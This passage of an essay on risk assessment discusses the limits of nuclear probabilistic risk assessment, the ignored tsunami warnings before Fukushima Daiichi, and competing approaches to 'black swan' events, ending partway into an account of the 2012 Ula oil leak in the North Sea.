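The best-documented gaps in past PRAs were known unknowns. Engineers already knew that plants can burn and that reactors shut down for refuelling. Yet the Reactor Safety Study gave fire only a cursory treatment, and analysts developed detailed fire models after a serious fire in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Around 1990, a French study found that the core damage frequency during shutdown and low-power operation could, in some conditions, be comparable to that at full power, so a full-power model would have left out about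 half of the total in those conditions. The NRC is still filling such gaps. In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025) report on low-power and shutdown accidents as part of a study meant to cover a whole nuclear site.

### Contributors that nobody has recognised

The flood calculation needed a frequency and a chance of core damage. Nobody can supply either for a contributor that hasn't been recognised. The chance of core damage cannot exceed 100%, but engineers cannot put an upper limit on the frequency of an event they haven't thought of.

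The accident record gives a rough upper limit on the frequency of core damage, because it includes accidents from every cause. American light-water reactors, the ordinary commercial type, have had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Treating all these reactors as alike, Siu and colleagues calculate a 95% probability that the true frequency is below about 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year. This limit is 40 times the illustrative plant's 2 in 100,000, so accidents from unrecognised causes could be many times more frequent than those from all recognised causes and still be consistent with the record.

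Drouin and colleagues conclude that unrecognised failures "cannot be addressed analytically". They rely instead on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring, which are three of the NRC's five principles for decisions that use a PRA. The other two are compliance with existing regulations and an acceptable effect on risk. They refer the reader to their chapter on Stage G, the NRC's own review, for safety margins, but that chapter is almost entirely about checking the operator's calculations.

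Defence in depth means putting several layers of protection between a fault and the public. In a reactor these include the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor vessel, the emergency cooling systems and the containment building. A safety margin is capacity beyond what the calculated load requires. Both can protect against causes that nobody has identified, because they respond to a condition regardless of its cause. A containment building holds in radioactive steam whatever made the fuel melt. A vessel that can take one and a half times the highest pressure its designers expect will survive a surge to 40% above that pressure, even if nobody foresaw it.

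Margins protect only against the kind of load the designers considered. Bensi and colleagues point out that flood assessments usually measure severity by water height, although waves, debris, erosion and the flood's duration can also destroy a barrier. An extra metre of wall helps against a higher flood but may do little against a floating tree trunk or a week of seepage.

Defence in depth is weakest against a single cause that defeats several layers. At the illustrative plant, analysts who overlooked the shared causes of generator failure would have estimated the frequency of the sequence at 1 in 500,000 per year instead of 1 in 100,000. Adding a third generator would reduce the chance that all of them fail independently from 0.04% to 0.0008%, but the chance that a shared cause disables all three would still be 0.16%.

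Natural hazards are especially likely to disable several layers of safety at once. A storm that damages a plant may also cut off its grid power and block the roads that repair crews need. Bensi and colleagues add that analysts tend to study earthquakes, winds and floods separately, and so may miss how they act together. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused then knocked out almost all the backup generators. The Browns Ferry fire had a similar effect because it burned cables that served several safety systems. Designers can reduce the danger without knowing the shared cause in advance if they make the layers different from one another. For instance, they can put one generator on higher ground and add a pump that needs no electricity.

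Monitoring is meant to reveal unrecognised causes before they do serious harm. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme reviews events at American plants for possible first steps towards core damage. Its staff use what they learn, such as single causes that affected several components, to update the agency's risk models. In 2024, operators submitted 165 event reports, of which the staff screened out 141 and analysed 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The programme can turn an unknown unknown into a known one, but only if the cause leads to a minor event first.

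### Should unknown causes have a probability?

Margins and monitoring do not change the calculated frequency. In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) object that a PRA gives the probability of failure from known, modelled causes, while those deciding whether to accept a risk need the probability of failure from any cause. They propose a "completeness factor", which is the first probability divided by the second. For new systems developed under time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle, they use an average factor of 0.3, meaning that known causes account for about 30% of the probability of failure. This figure is roughly in line with NASA's guidelines.

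In their worked example, a PRA gives a mean failure probability of 10%, but the analysts had previously estimated 30% from other evidence. Combining the two by Bayes' rule, with the factor of 0.3, gives 32%. A manager willing to accept a 20% risk would approve the system based on the PRA alone but reject it after the correction.

The completeness factor is better supported than a bare catch-all, because NASA has compared the Shuttle's known risks with its total risk. But the factor for a new system is still a judgement, and the estimated total depends heavily on it. A PRA result of 10% would suggest a total of about 17% with a factor of 0.6, and 33% with a factor of 0.3. The PRA also barely changed the analysts' estimate in the example, moving it from 30% to 32%. Dividing the illustrative plant's 2 in 100,000 by 0.3 would give nearly 7 in 100,000, but nobody has shown that a factor for new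 spacecraft suits reactors with decades of operation.

A total also doesn't show an engineer what to strengthen. Everett and Dezfuli partly address this by spreading the probability of unknown causes over the parts of the system, so that designers can see which parts are more likely to have a hidden weakness and give those parts more margin. They also point out that a long run of successful operation should sharply reduce the probability of unknown causes, even though it hardly changes the estimates for known ones.

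Everett and Dezfuli are right about the common practice of comparing an uncorrected PRA result with a limit on total risk. The comparison assumes a correction factor of 1, which is usually a worse judgement than a rough estimate. But the corrected figure is too uncertain to settle a close decision. In the 1980s GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned that "many unknowns" would continue to affect PRAs, and advised the NRC not to use their estimates as the sole or primary basis for decisions. NRC policy is now to treat a PRA as one input among several.

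### Testing PRAs against the accident record

If PRAs leave out a lot, there should have been more accidents than they imply. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of core damage frequency for 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of 5 in 100,000, or one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. The table shows what has actually happened. Its figures come from Siu and colleagues, except for the count to the end of 2021, which comes from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*.

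| Reactors and accidents counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 reactor-years |
| Power reactors worldwide, doubtful cases excluded | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 reactor-years |
| Power reactors worldwide, to the end of 2021 | 10 | over 19,000 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| Power reactors worldwide, broad definition | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
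| Boiling-water reactors with Mark I or II containments | 3 | 1,900 | 630 reactor-years |

These frequencies are between 5 and 30 times the median PRA estimate, but they are based on few accidents. If the median estimate had always been right for every American reactor, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%, so Three Mile Island alone is weak evidence against the estimates. Worldwide, the second row counts six accidents, but three were at Fukushima Daiichi and had the same cause, which leaves four separate events. At the median frequency, the chance of four or more in 15,400 reactor-years is less than 1%, so reactors around the world have almost certainly been more dangerous, on average, than the typical estimate for an American plant today.

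The NRC objects that plants are not interchangeable. The world record includes Chernobyl, whose design was very different from American reactors', and operators have made many improvements since Three Mile Island, some of them because of PRAs. NRC staff gave these reasons for rejecting a member of the public's argument that the licence renewal of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio should use global statistics. Visualizing Energy also judges the present risk to be significantly lower than its ratio suggests. Siu and colleagues accept, however, that a large gap between the record and the estimates can usefully prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

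This is a good reason not to apply a world average to a single plant. It is a weaker defence of the PRAs, because nobody has worked out how much of the gap comes from differences between plants, how much from later improvements, and how much from wrong numbers or missing accident sequences in the PRAs. The record therefore can't show how complete PRAs are, but it gives no grounds for assuming that they are complete.

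Modelling choices alone may be enough to produce a gap of this size. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared eleven Japanese reactors with American ones of the same generation and broadly similar design. The average core damage frequency from internal faults was about 2.5 in a million per year for the Japanese reactors and 24 in a million for the American ones. One major safety facility that Japanese operators have added since 2011 only about halves the frequency, far too little to explain the difference. Japanese analysts also use lower failure rates for some important components, including diesel generators. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that the low figures reflect data, assumptions and modelling choices as well as equipment, and are not direct measures of safety.

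Omissions from a PRA matter most when the calculated frequency is lowest. For new reactor designs, PRA estimates run from about 2 in a million per reactor-year down to 4 in 100 million. A missing contributor of 1 in a million would add only 2% to the median for existing American plants, but it would be 25 times the lowest estimate for a new design. That lowest estimate, one accident in 25 million reactor-years, is therefore good evidence that the designers have dealt with the accidents on their list, but very weak evidence about any others.

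## Fukushima Daiichi: a black swan or an ignored warning

Before 2011, Japanese risk assessments put the chance of core damage at about 1 in a million per reactor per year. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, three reactor cores suffered severe damage, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes. The industry's planning for severe accidents had considered internal faults, such as broken machinery and operator errors, but left out earthquakes and tsunamis, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. But engineers had been estimating tsunami heights at the site since the 1960s.

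### What the estimates showed

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, received its construction permits between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that a tsunami would reach at most 3.1 metres. The wave from the 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached that height at Onahama, a port about 40 km to the south. At the four reactors that the flood later hit hardest, the builders put the emergency seawater pumps 4 metres above sea level and the reactor and turbine buildings at 10 metres. According to the Investigation Committee, a wave above 4 metres would therefore stop the seawater cooling, and one above 10 metres would also disable the batteries and the emergency diesel generators.

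The table shows how the estimates changed. Most of its figures come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), a study for the US National Academies. Heights are measured from a reference sea level at Onahama.

| Date | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | The 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.7 m |
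| 2007 | Fukushima Prefecture's disaster plan | about 5.0 m |
| 2007 | Ibaraki Prefecture's disaster plan | 4.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake | wave of 8.4–10.2 m, flooding the site to 13.7–15.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial calculation for the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The Society's method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | What happened | wave of about 13 m, flooding the site to 15.5 m |

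TEPCO raised the seawater pumps in response to the 2002 estimate and again in 2009. Both times it followed the civil engineers' method, which used only tsunamis whose heights people had reliably recorded, in practice those of the last three or four centuries.

The Jogan tsunami of 869 was too old to count, but it had left sand far inland, and in 2001 researchers suggested that large tsunamis might strike this coast every 800 to 1,100 years. Japanese scientists studied it more closely after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. TEPCO's own survey found deposits north of the plant, at elevations of up to 4 metres, but none to the south. In June 2009 a senior geologist from a government-affiliated laboratory warned a government committee about the danger.

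TEPCO's trial calculations of 2008 used two sources. One was a 2002 assessment by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, which had concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench. To apply this to the plant, TEPCO's analysts moved a model of an earthquake off the Sanriku coast, about 200 km to the north, to the sea off Fukushima. The calculated flood reached more than 5 metres above the ground on which the reactor buildings stood. The other source was a new model of the Jogan tsunami by the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues. It gave a lower wave, but one still about 3 metres higher than the wave for which TEPCO raised its pumps the following year.

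The analysts reported the higher estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the company's nuclear siting division. *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), a press report, gives the company's account of what followed. In June 2008, Muto approved a plan to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to review its method. TEPCO and other operators asked the Society in 2009 and expected a new method in 2013. By June 2010, the estimate had reached Ichiro Takekuro, the executive vice president in charge of nuclear plants, but the board never discussed it. While waiting for the new method, TEPCO did nothing to protect the plant against the higher waves.

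TEPCO staff told the National Research Council that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that neither the Society nor government agencies believed there was a large tsunami source there, and that the source of the Jogan tsunami was still uncertain. The statement about government agencies is hard to reconcile with the 2002 assessment. The lack of a record was also weak evidence against such an earthquake. If one occurs every 1,000 years on average, there is a 67% chance that 400 years of records will contain none. The uncertainty about the Jogan tsunami was real, but it was a reason to doubt the exact height. The company had already raised its pumps twice because of calculations.

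The forecast flood of 15.7 metres was close to the actual 15.5 metres partly by luck, so hindsight can make the forecast look better than it was. The analysts had assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake and a wave of at most 10.2 metres, but the earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and the wave was about 13 metres high. Nuclear Engineering International reported that TEPCO stated in December 2011 that nobody had predicted a 13-metre tsunami from historical and geographical models. That is defensible as a statement about the wave, but it omits that TEPCO's own analysts had forecast a 15.7-metre flood.

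### Who was surprised

For the engineers who made the trial calculations, a flood above 10 metres was a known unknown, because they had estimated its height but knew they could not say how likely it was. But *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (Perrow, 2011) quotes Tsuneo Futami, a nuclear engineer who ran the plant in the late 1990s: "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind". If he meant this literally, he had overlooked the tsunami figure in the plant's own permits.

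The TEPCO managers Muto and Takekuro knew of the estimate, so the flood was a known unknown for them too. They seem to have put it aside as too speculative, much as a roulette player who has heard of the double zero might wrongly rule it out. Other TEPCO officials told the Investigation Committee that they had never thought about natural disasters beyond the design assumptions. For them the flood was an unknown unknown, although colleagues had calculated it. Norwegian risk researchers call this an "unknown known".

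The regulator had less excuse than those officials. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency received TEPCO's new tsunami assessment in 2002 and made no particular comment. According to the Investigation Committee's summary, it received reports on the trial calculations in August and September 2009 and again in March 2011, and did not ask for protective work. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body, spent five years revising its earthquake guidelines without a tsunami specialist on the panel. Officials also had a reason not to examine the risk too closely, because the government had argued in court that its existing rules made reactors safe enough, and new rules on severe accidents might have looked like an admission that they did not.

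Most of the public knew about tsunamis but had no reason to know how low the pumps stood or what TEPCO had calculated in 2008. For them, the failure of three reactors at once was probably an unknown unknown. Exceptions included a member of parliament who, according to Perrow, raised the tsunami risk with TEPCO at least 20 times in 2003.

Fukushima was therefore a black swan for much of the public and for some people inside TEPCO, but not for those who had the estimates and could have acted on them. Their defenders can point out that Taleb's definition requires that nothing in the past "convincingly" pointed to the event. Japanese judges have disagreed on almost exactly this question. In 2019 a criminal court acquitted Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman of negligence, and a higher court upheld the verdict (The Standard, *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*). In July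 2022 a judge in a shareholders' civil case found that four former executives had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami and ordered them to pay 13.32 trillion yen, or about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025 because it found that the tsunami had not been foreseeable (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). The judges did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025), and the plaintiffs said they would appeal.

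When a court decides whether an event was foreseeable, it judges whether the evidence was strong enough to oblige somebody to act. Judges can find the evidence too weak and still accept that the executives had seen it, so the 2025 ruling doesn't make the flood an unknown unknown.

The earthquake is a better candidate for a black swan than the flood. Japan's 2005 hazard map gave a maximum magnitude of 7.7 to 8.0 off Fukushima and the neighbouring prefecture of Miyagi. The 2009 map divided the region into five zones, and its makers did not consider a rupture across several of them, which is what happened. But papers published in 2007 and 2008 had already suggested that a magnitude 9 earthquake could strike wherever one tectonic plate slides under another. The National Research Council found no sign that Japanese disaster planners had considered these papers. People may disagree about whether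 Fukushima was a black swan because some are thinking of the earthquake and others of the flood.

In an interview published on 24 March 2011 as *What's next for nuclear power* (O'Keefe, 2011), Taleb criticized a 2003 safety standard under which a fatal radiation accident should happen less than once in a million years. He pointed out that such an accident had almost happened eight years later. He blamed "the criminal stupidity of statistical science" and argued that nobody can measure the risk of rare events. He said little about whether Fukushima was a black swan.

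He was right to distrust the figure, but wrong to guess that somebody had measured the risk with a formula. The original design height came from a wave observed at Onahama, with no estimate of probability, and the accident planners left tsunamis out entirely. A crude estimate would have helped. If a tsunami like that of 869 came once in 1,000 years, a core damage frequency of 1 in a million per year would require the plant to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage when the wave struck. That chance was implausibly low for a plant whose pumps stood below the height of the wave.

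Taleb also wanted everyone in the chain of responsibility to suffer when things go wrong: "Every captain should go down with every ship". The 2022 judgment came close to this for four executives, but it was reversed. If courts excuse whatever was not clearly foreseeable, managers have little incentive to investigate a doubtful warning. In June 2022, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, Japan's Supreme Court also found the state not responsible in four class actions by victims.

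### "Black swan" as an excuse for waiting

After the accident, officials said repeatedly that the tsunami had been beyond their assumptions. The Investigation Committee did not accept this as an excuse. In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2012) argues more generally that people in industry and government have used both phrases as excuses to wait for an accident before addressing the risk.

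She uses black swans to represent epistemic uncertainty and perfect storms to represent aleatory uncertainty. In ordinary use, a perfect storm is a rare coincidence of individually familiar conditions, so an analyst can in principle work out how often they will occur together.

Fukushima has features of both. Suppose a plant loses grid power for one day every 20 years and a great tsunami comes once in 1,000 years. If the two were independent, they would fall on the same day about once in 7.3 million years, which would be a perfect storm. But a great offshore earthquake can cause both, so the true frequency may be closer to once in 1,000 years. People who call such an accident a perfect storm may be mistaking their ignorance of a common cause for extraordinary bad luck.

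Paté-Cornell accepts that statistics alone are often inadequate for rare events, because the sample is too small or the system has changed since the data were collected. She recommends using all the available information, including expert judgement, and expressing the result as a Bayesian probability, which measures how strongly someone believes something given the evidence. This probability combines both types of uncertainty in one number.

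The method would have helped with the 2008 estimate. Suppose a sceptical manager at TEPCO had thought there was only a 10% chance that the government's earthquake researchers were right about Fukushima. Suppose also that, if they were right, a wave above 10 metres would come once in 1,000 years. The manager's probability for such a wave would be

0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000 per year.

That wave would disable the generators, so this is roughly the chance of a severe accident, 100 times the official figure for core damage. A manager who gave the researchers only a 1% chance of being right would still get 10 times the official figure. The numbers are invented, but they show that TEPCO could have decided whether to protect the plant without first settling the scientific question. The deposits found north of the site should have raised the 10% estimate, and the lack of deposits to the south should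 have lowered it somewhat.

A single probability loses some information. Under the axioms of rational choice associated with John von Neumann, a decision-maker may be averse to risk but must treat two dangers alike if they have the same consequences and the same overall probability. A plant owner might still worry more about a danger whose yearly probability could be 1 in 1,000 or almost nothing than about one that engineers have measured at 1 in 10,000. Paté-Cornell allows for this preference, which economists call ambiguity aversion. An owner with this preference would have had another reason to act on the 2008 estimate.

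She also recommends that organisations monitor early signals and near-misses, reinforce the system, prepare a thoughtful response, and examine people's incentives. She doesn't claim that any of this can predict accidents. Putting numbers on risks is meant to help people manage them in advance instead of reacting to the latest headlines.

This is persuasive for causes that somebody has proposed, but the method helps less with others, which, like the double zero, are missing from the list of possibilities that evidence could support. Monitoring near-misses helps only if there are some, and TEPCO had operated for 40 years without a tsunami directly hitting any of its plants.

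That leaves reinforcement and response, which can work without a list of causes. For example, an earthquake in July 2007 started a fire at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and by February 2008 the company had stationed fire engines at all its nuclear plants. It also built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO had bought the engines to fight fires, but in 2011 the staff at Fukushima Daiichi used them to pump water into the reactors after a flood. Some planning would have made the engines more useful. Nobody had decided which team would connect them to the reactors, and after the plant superintendent asked staff to consider it, about 11 hours passed before any water went in. Paté-Cornell's method therefore relies on general precautions like these when there are no more identified causes to assess.

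### Planning for consequences

Eighteen months before the accident, Avinash Nafday, a civil engineer at a California state agency, had proposed starting from such precautions. Engineers usually define risk by combining the likelihood of an event with its consequences. *Strategies for Managing the Consequences of Black Swan Events* (Nafday, 2009) argues that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a black swan, so risk management based on this definition cannot deal with one. Nafday recommends that engineers instead think through the harm that could follow and design against it.

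His proposals include safer sites, barriers, dividing a system into sections so that damage cannot spread, and reactors that gravity and natural circulation can cool without pumps. Some measures are cheap. If a wharf might collapse and break the oil pipeline attached to it, the owner can move the pipeline to its own supports and leave the wharf as it is. Procedures can also help. The operating manual at Port Blair, in India's Andaman Islands, required ships to leave whenever the ground shook violently. In December 2004, all 20 vessels in the port cut their moorings, although nobody there knew that a tsunami was coming. The first wave arrived 50 minutes after the earthquake, and there were no casualties.

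The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the foundation pit of a reactor under construction on India's east coast, and the builders moved the reactor to higher ground. In 2011, elevation protected Japan's Onagawa plant. It was only 80 km from the epicentre, compared with 150 km for Fukushima Daiichi, but it stood 14.8 metres above the reference sea level and the wave reached 13 metres, so the main site stayed dry. One of the plant's five outside power lines also survived, and all three reactors shut down safely.

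A planner at Fukushima Daiichi who started from consequences would have asked what the staff would do if all the power failed, whatever the reason. TEPCO had planned to borrow power from a neighbouring reactor, which would work only if that reactor still had power. The site had no suitable stock of batteries, cables, air compressors or power-supply vehicles, and no manual for working without power. A mission from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, concluded that the plant's defence in depth against tsunamis was insufficient.

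Others drew conclusions like Nafday's after the accident. Perrow wanted engineers to supplement "probabilistic" thinking with "possibilistic" thinking, the sociologist Lee Clarke's term for taking worst cases seriously even when they have no precedent. Luxat (2013), in *Accidents, "Black Swans" and Risk*, proposed removing very rare and highly uncertain events from probabilistic risk assessment and dealing with them through emergency planning.

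Nafday's measures depend on some idea of what is likely, which weakens his argument. Someone who builds away from a flood plain already believes that floods are more likely there than on a hill. Onagawa's margin over the wave was 1.8 metres, and the earthquake lowered the nearby coast by as much as 1.2 metres. Whoever chose the site's height had some sea level in mind, and considering consequences alone would not have provided one. Nafday also concedes that designing for extremes can be prohibitively expensive, and that his strategies are optional for rare events whose likelihood is known.

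### Where should such planning stop?

TEPCO officials raised the main objection when they told the Investigation Committee that once they began to assume external natural disasters, there would be "no end to it". The problem is real, even if the remark sounds self-serving given what happened. A planner who considers only consequences has to take a meteorite as seriously as a tsunami, and Nafday does mention meteorites.

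American security policy after 11 September 2001 shows what can go wrong. Mueller and Stewart (2016), in *The curse of the Black Swan*, argue that the extreme impact of such events comes mostly from the reaction to them. They compare the attacks with the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight from Canada, which killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about as large as the American one in 2001, but Canada responded by tightening airport security and opening a police investigation, while the United States invaded Afghanistan.

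Mueller and Stewart distinguish between harbingers and aberrations. A harbinger shows that people had underestimated a danger, so a costly response may be justified, while an aberration was unlikely and remains so. Because black swans are outliers, they argue, most are probably aberrations, but people treat them as harbingers for years afterward. About 75% of Americans thought another attack with large loss of life was likely in the near future, a figure that had scarcely changed since the days after the 2001 attacks. The share who worried that they or a family member would become a victim was around 40% at the end of 2001 and had also hardly changed since. Yet an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 4 million per year, even counting the 2001 attacks.

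With that figure, we can ask when to stop spending more on security. In a country of 320 million people, 1 in 4 million means an average of 80 deaths a year. A hypothetical security measure that cost $1 billion a year and prevented all of them would cost $12.5 million per life saved. If it prevented a tenth of them, it would cost $125 million per life saved, and the money would probably save more people elsewhere. This comparison requires an estimate of likelihood. Mueller and Stewart observe that without one, any proposal to cut a wasteful measure meets the reply that it will make people "less safe".

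A single day accounts for most of the deaths behind the figure, and an average that depends so heavily on one event is a poor guide to how large the next one might be. The lack of a second attack on that scale might also be partly due to the security measures. Mueller and Stewart's best evidence against this is that scarcely any terrorist attack anywhere, before or after 2001, has done even a tenth as much damage. This makes it more likely that the attack was an "aberration", though nobody could have safely concluded that in October 2001.

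Their example also differs from Nafday's proposal. The most expensive reactions to the attacks were wars against particular enemies, whereas he wants engineers to limit the damage at particular facilities before anything happens. His side can also reply to TEPCO's officials that, although the possible causes are endless, a reactor has only a few essential needs, mainly electricity, cooling water and a way to get the water in. Protecting these against flooding did not require a wall around the plant. The National Research Council suggests that TEPCO could have moved the seawater pumps, raised the generators, batteries and switchgear, sealed the entrances to buildings, or put backup equipment on higher ground. It cautions that these steps might not have kept the flood out, but they might have reduced the damage and given operators more time.

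This reply identifies what to protect, but not how much protection it needs. In Iwate, farther north, the 2011 tsunami reached almost 40 metres in one place. An engineer who has decided to move the generators uphill still has to choose between 15 metres and 40, and needs some idea of how often the sea reaches each height. Paté-Cornell has the stronger argument here, because even a rough probability gives the engineer a reason to choose a particular height. Nafday's best answer is that people can also settle for too little protection when an estimate reassures them, and the Japanese industry had such an estimate, 1 in a million.

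Both objections are reasonable, but they apply to different decisions. Engineers can decide that a plant needs a backup source of power without knowing what might destroy the main one. To choose where to put the backup and how much to spend on it, they need estimates for the causes they know about and a safety margin for those they don't. In 2008, TEPCO's managers had a specific cause, an estimated flood level and several fairly modest precautions to choose from, so either approach would have given them reason to act.

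## The Norwegian offshore industry's definition of a black swan

The flood at Fukushima Daiichi surprised some TEPCO officials even though their colleagues had calculated it. Norway's oil and gas industry counts this kind of surprise as a black swan and has tried to get its engineers to look for it. The main guide is *Black Swans* (2017), the English version of a report by the industry's trade body, the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association. Terje Aven, a professor of risk at the University of Stavanger, was a key contributor.

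The report defines a black swan as an event with serious consequences that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs. As with Taleb's definition, whether an event qualifies depends on the observer, and people can explain the event afterwards. But the Norwegian definition does not include Taleb's requirement that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to the event, so it also covers events that experts had described or that had already happened somewhere else.

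### A new definition of risk

Engineers have often defined risk as the likelihood of an incident multiplied by its consequences. By this measure, an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 100 people is no worse than one with a 1 in 10 chance per year of killing one person, because both kill an average of 0.1 people a year. The product doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is, or how well anyone knows the likelihood and consequences. The Norwegian Government's *Risk, development and follow-up*, part of a white paper on offshore safety, calls this approach insufficient and warns that risk assessments may rely on incorrect assumptions or too little knowledge.

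On 1 January 2015, Norway's offshore safety regulator, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority and now Havtil, redefined risk as "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". Probability is now one way to describe the uncertainty rather than part of the definition. The regulator wanted to keep companies from making important decisions "on too flimsy a basis" and hoped for fewer serious incidents. But the new wording appears only in guidelines and imposed no new requirements. It also leaves engineers to work out how to describe the uncertainty, a problem the association's report addresses.

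### Three types of surprise

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) divides black swans into three types because they call for different measures. Aven defines an unknown unknown as an event that nobody knows about, including scientists. The association gives a new type of virus as an example and thinks such events are not very likely in an industry with long experience. An unknown known is an event that the people assessing a risk have left out but that somebody else knows about. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are an example, because the hijackers knew about them in advance. The third type is an event that people have identified but consider so improbable that they don't expect it to happen.

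The association puts the Fukushima tsunami in the third type, which fits only the managers who saw the 2008 estimate and set it aside.

Aven defines "unknown unknown" more narrowly than usual. If the term means a gap in knowledge that a particular person doesn't know about, his first two types both qualify. His third type is the mistake of the roulette player who has heard of the double zero but wrongly rules it out.

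The types can be hard to tell apart. Until about 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and experiments seemed to confirm it. But the experimenters had used too little gas, and later tests with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open air. The danger could count as an unknown unknown, because nobody knew of it, or as the third type, because people had considered it and ruled it out.

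Whether an accident is surprising also depends on how many platforms one considers. If an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year on one platform, the crew will not expect it. Across 100 such platforms, the chance is about 1 in 100 per year, or nearly 10% over a decade, so a regulator should not be astonished if it happens on one of them.

### Probability and the strength of knowledge

The association treats a probability as an analyst's degree of belief and writes it as P(A|K), the probability of an event A given background knowledge K, which includes the analyst's data, models and assumptions. Suppose A is a large leak on a particular platform next year. Records from other platforms might show 2 such leaks per 100 platform-years. If this platform has never had a large leak but has had quite a few smaller ones, the analyst might settle on 5 in 100. An analyst with different knowledge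 could choose another figure, and the association holds that no single figure is correct.

The number alone does not show how good K is. An analyst might assign a 50% probability to both heads on a coin toss and a terrorist attack. The figure for the coin is based on the coin's symmetry and long experience, while the figure for the attack may be little more than a guess.

Two coins can show why this matters. Suppose a gambler knows that one coin is normal but has never seen the other, which could be biased to any degree. She has no reason to favour either side, so she gives each coin a 50% chance of heads. If she has to bet on a single toss immediately, the two coins are equally good. But suppose she can watch first, and each coin comes up heads five times in a row. Her probability of heads for the normal coin is still 50%. For the other coin, if she thought at first that every degree of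 bias was equally likely, it is now

(5 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 86%.

A probability based on weak knowledge can change a lot when new evidence arrives, so investigating before acting on it is more worthwhile.

The association therefore wants analysts to rate the strength of their knowledge alongside each probability. The rating depends on whether the assumptions are reliable, the data and models are good, experts agree and the phenomena are well understood. The rating is then used to help decide whether a risk is acceptable.

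| Calculated probability | Strong knowledge | Moderate knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Far below the limit** | Accept | Accept | Give the calculation little weight |
| **Somewhat below the limit** | Accept | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |
| **Above the limit** | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |

Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, and analysts with moderate knowledge calculate a probability of 1 in 15,000. They could accept the risk if they only compared it with the limit, but the association's rule requires them to reduce it. When knowledge is weak, the true risk may be smaller or larger than calculated, but by design only the possibility that it is larger affects the decision.

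A more serious weakness is that the analysts rate their own knowledge. A team that has never heard of a danger will not notice its absence from the analysis, and may honestly rate its knowledge as strong. The rating works best for gaps that the team already suspects, which are known unknowns. The team needs outside help to find the others.

### The leak on Ula

The association's fourth chapter describes a leak on Ula, a North Sea field that BP operated. On 29 March 2012, inspectors found salt building up on a valve that had begun to seep. The valve was on the water outlet of a separator, the vessel that divides the wells' output into oil, gas and water. BP assessed the risk and decided to replace the valve during a maintenance shutdown in the summer of 2013. Until then, staff would check it about every other week.

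On 12 September 2012, a gas compressor stopped and the pressure in the separator rose from about 18 bar to 24, still within the design limit. The bolts holding the valve together broke, and about 20 cubic metres of oil and 1,600 kilograms of gas escaped. Nobody was hurt. Only three people were on the production platform that morning because of preparations for a shutdown test, but at other times more than ten might be working near the valve. Production stopped for 67 days. The Petroleum Safety Authority's investigation report, *Hydrocarbon leak on the Ula P facility, 12 September 2012* (2013), concludes that the leak could have killed a number of people.

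The bolts were made of a stainless steel that can crack if hot, salty water touches it. The water in the pipe was very salty and about 120°C, so the steel was suitable only as long as the water did not reach the bolts. It reached them when the valve leaked internally.

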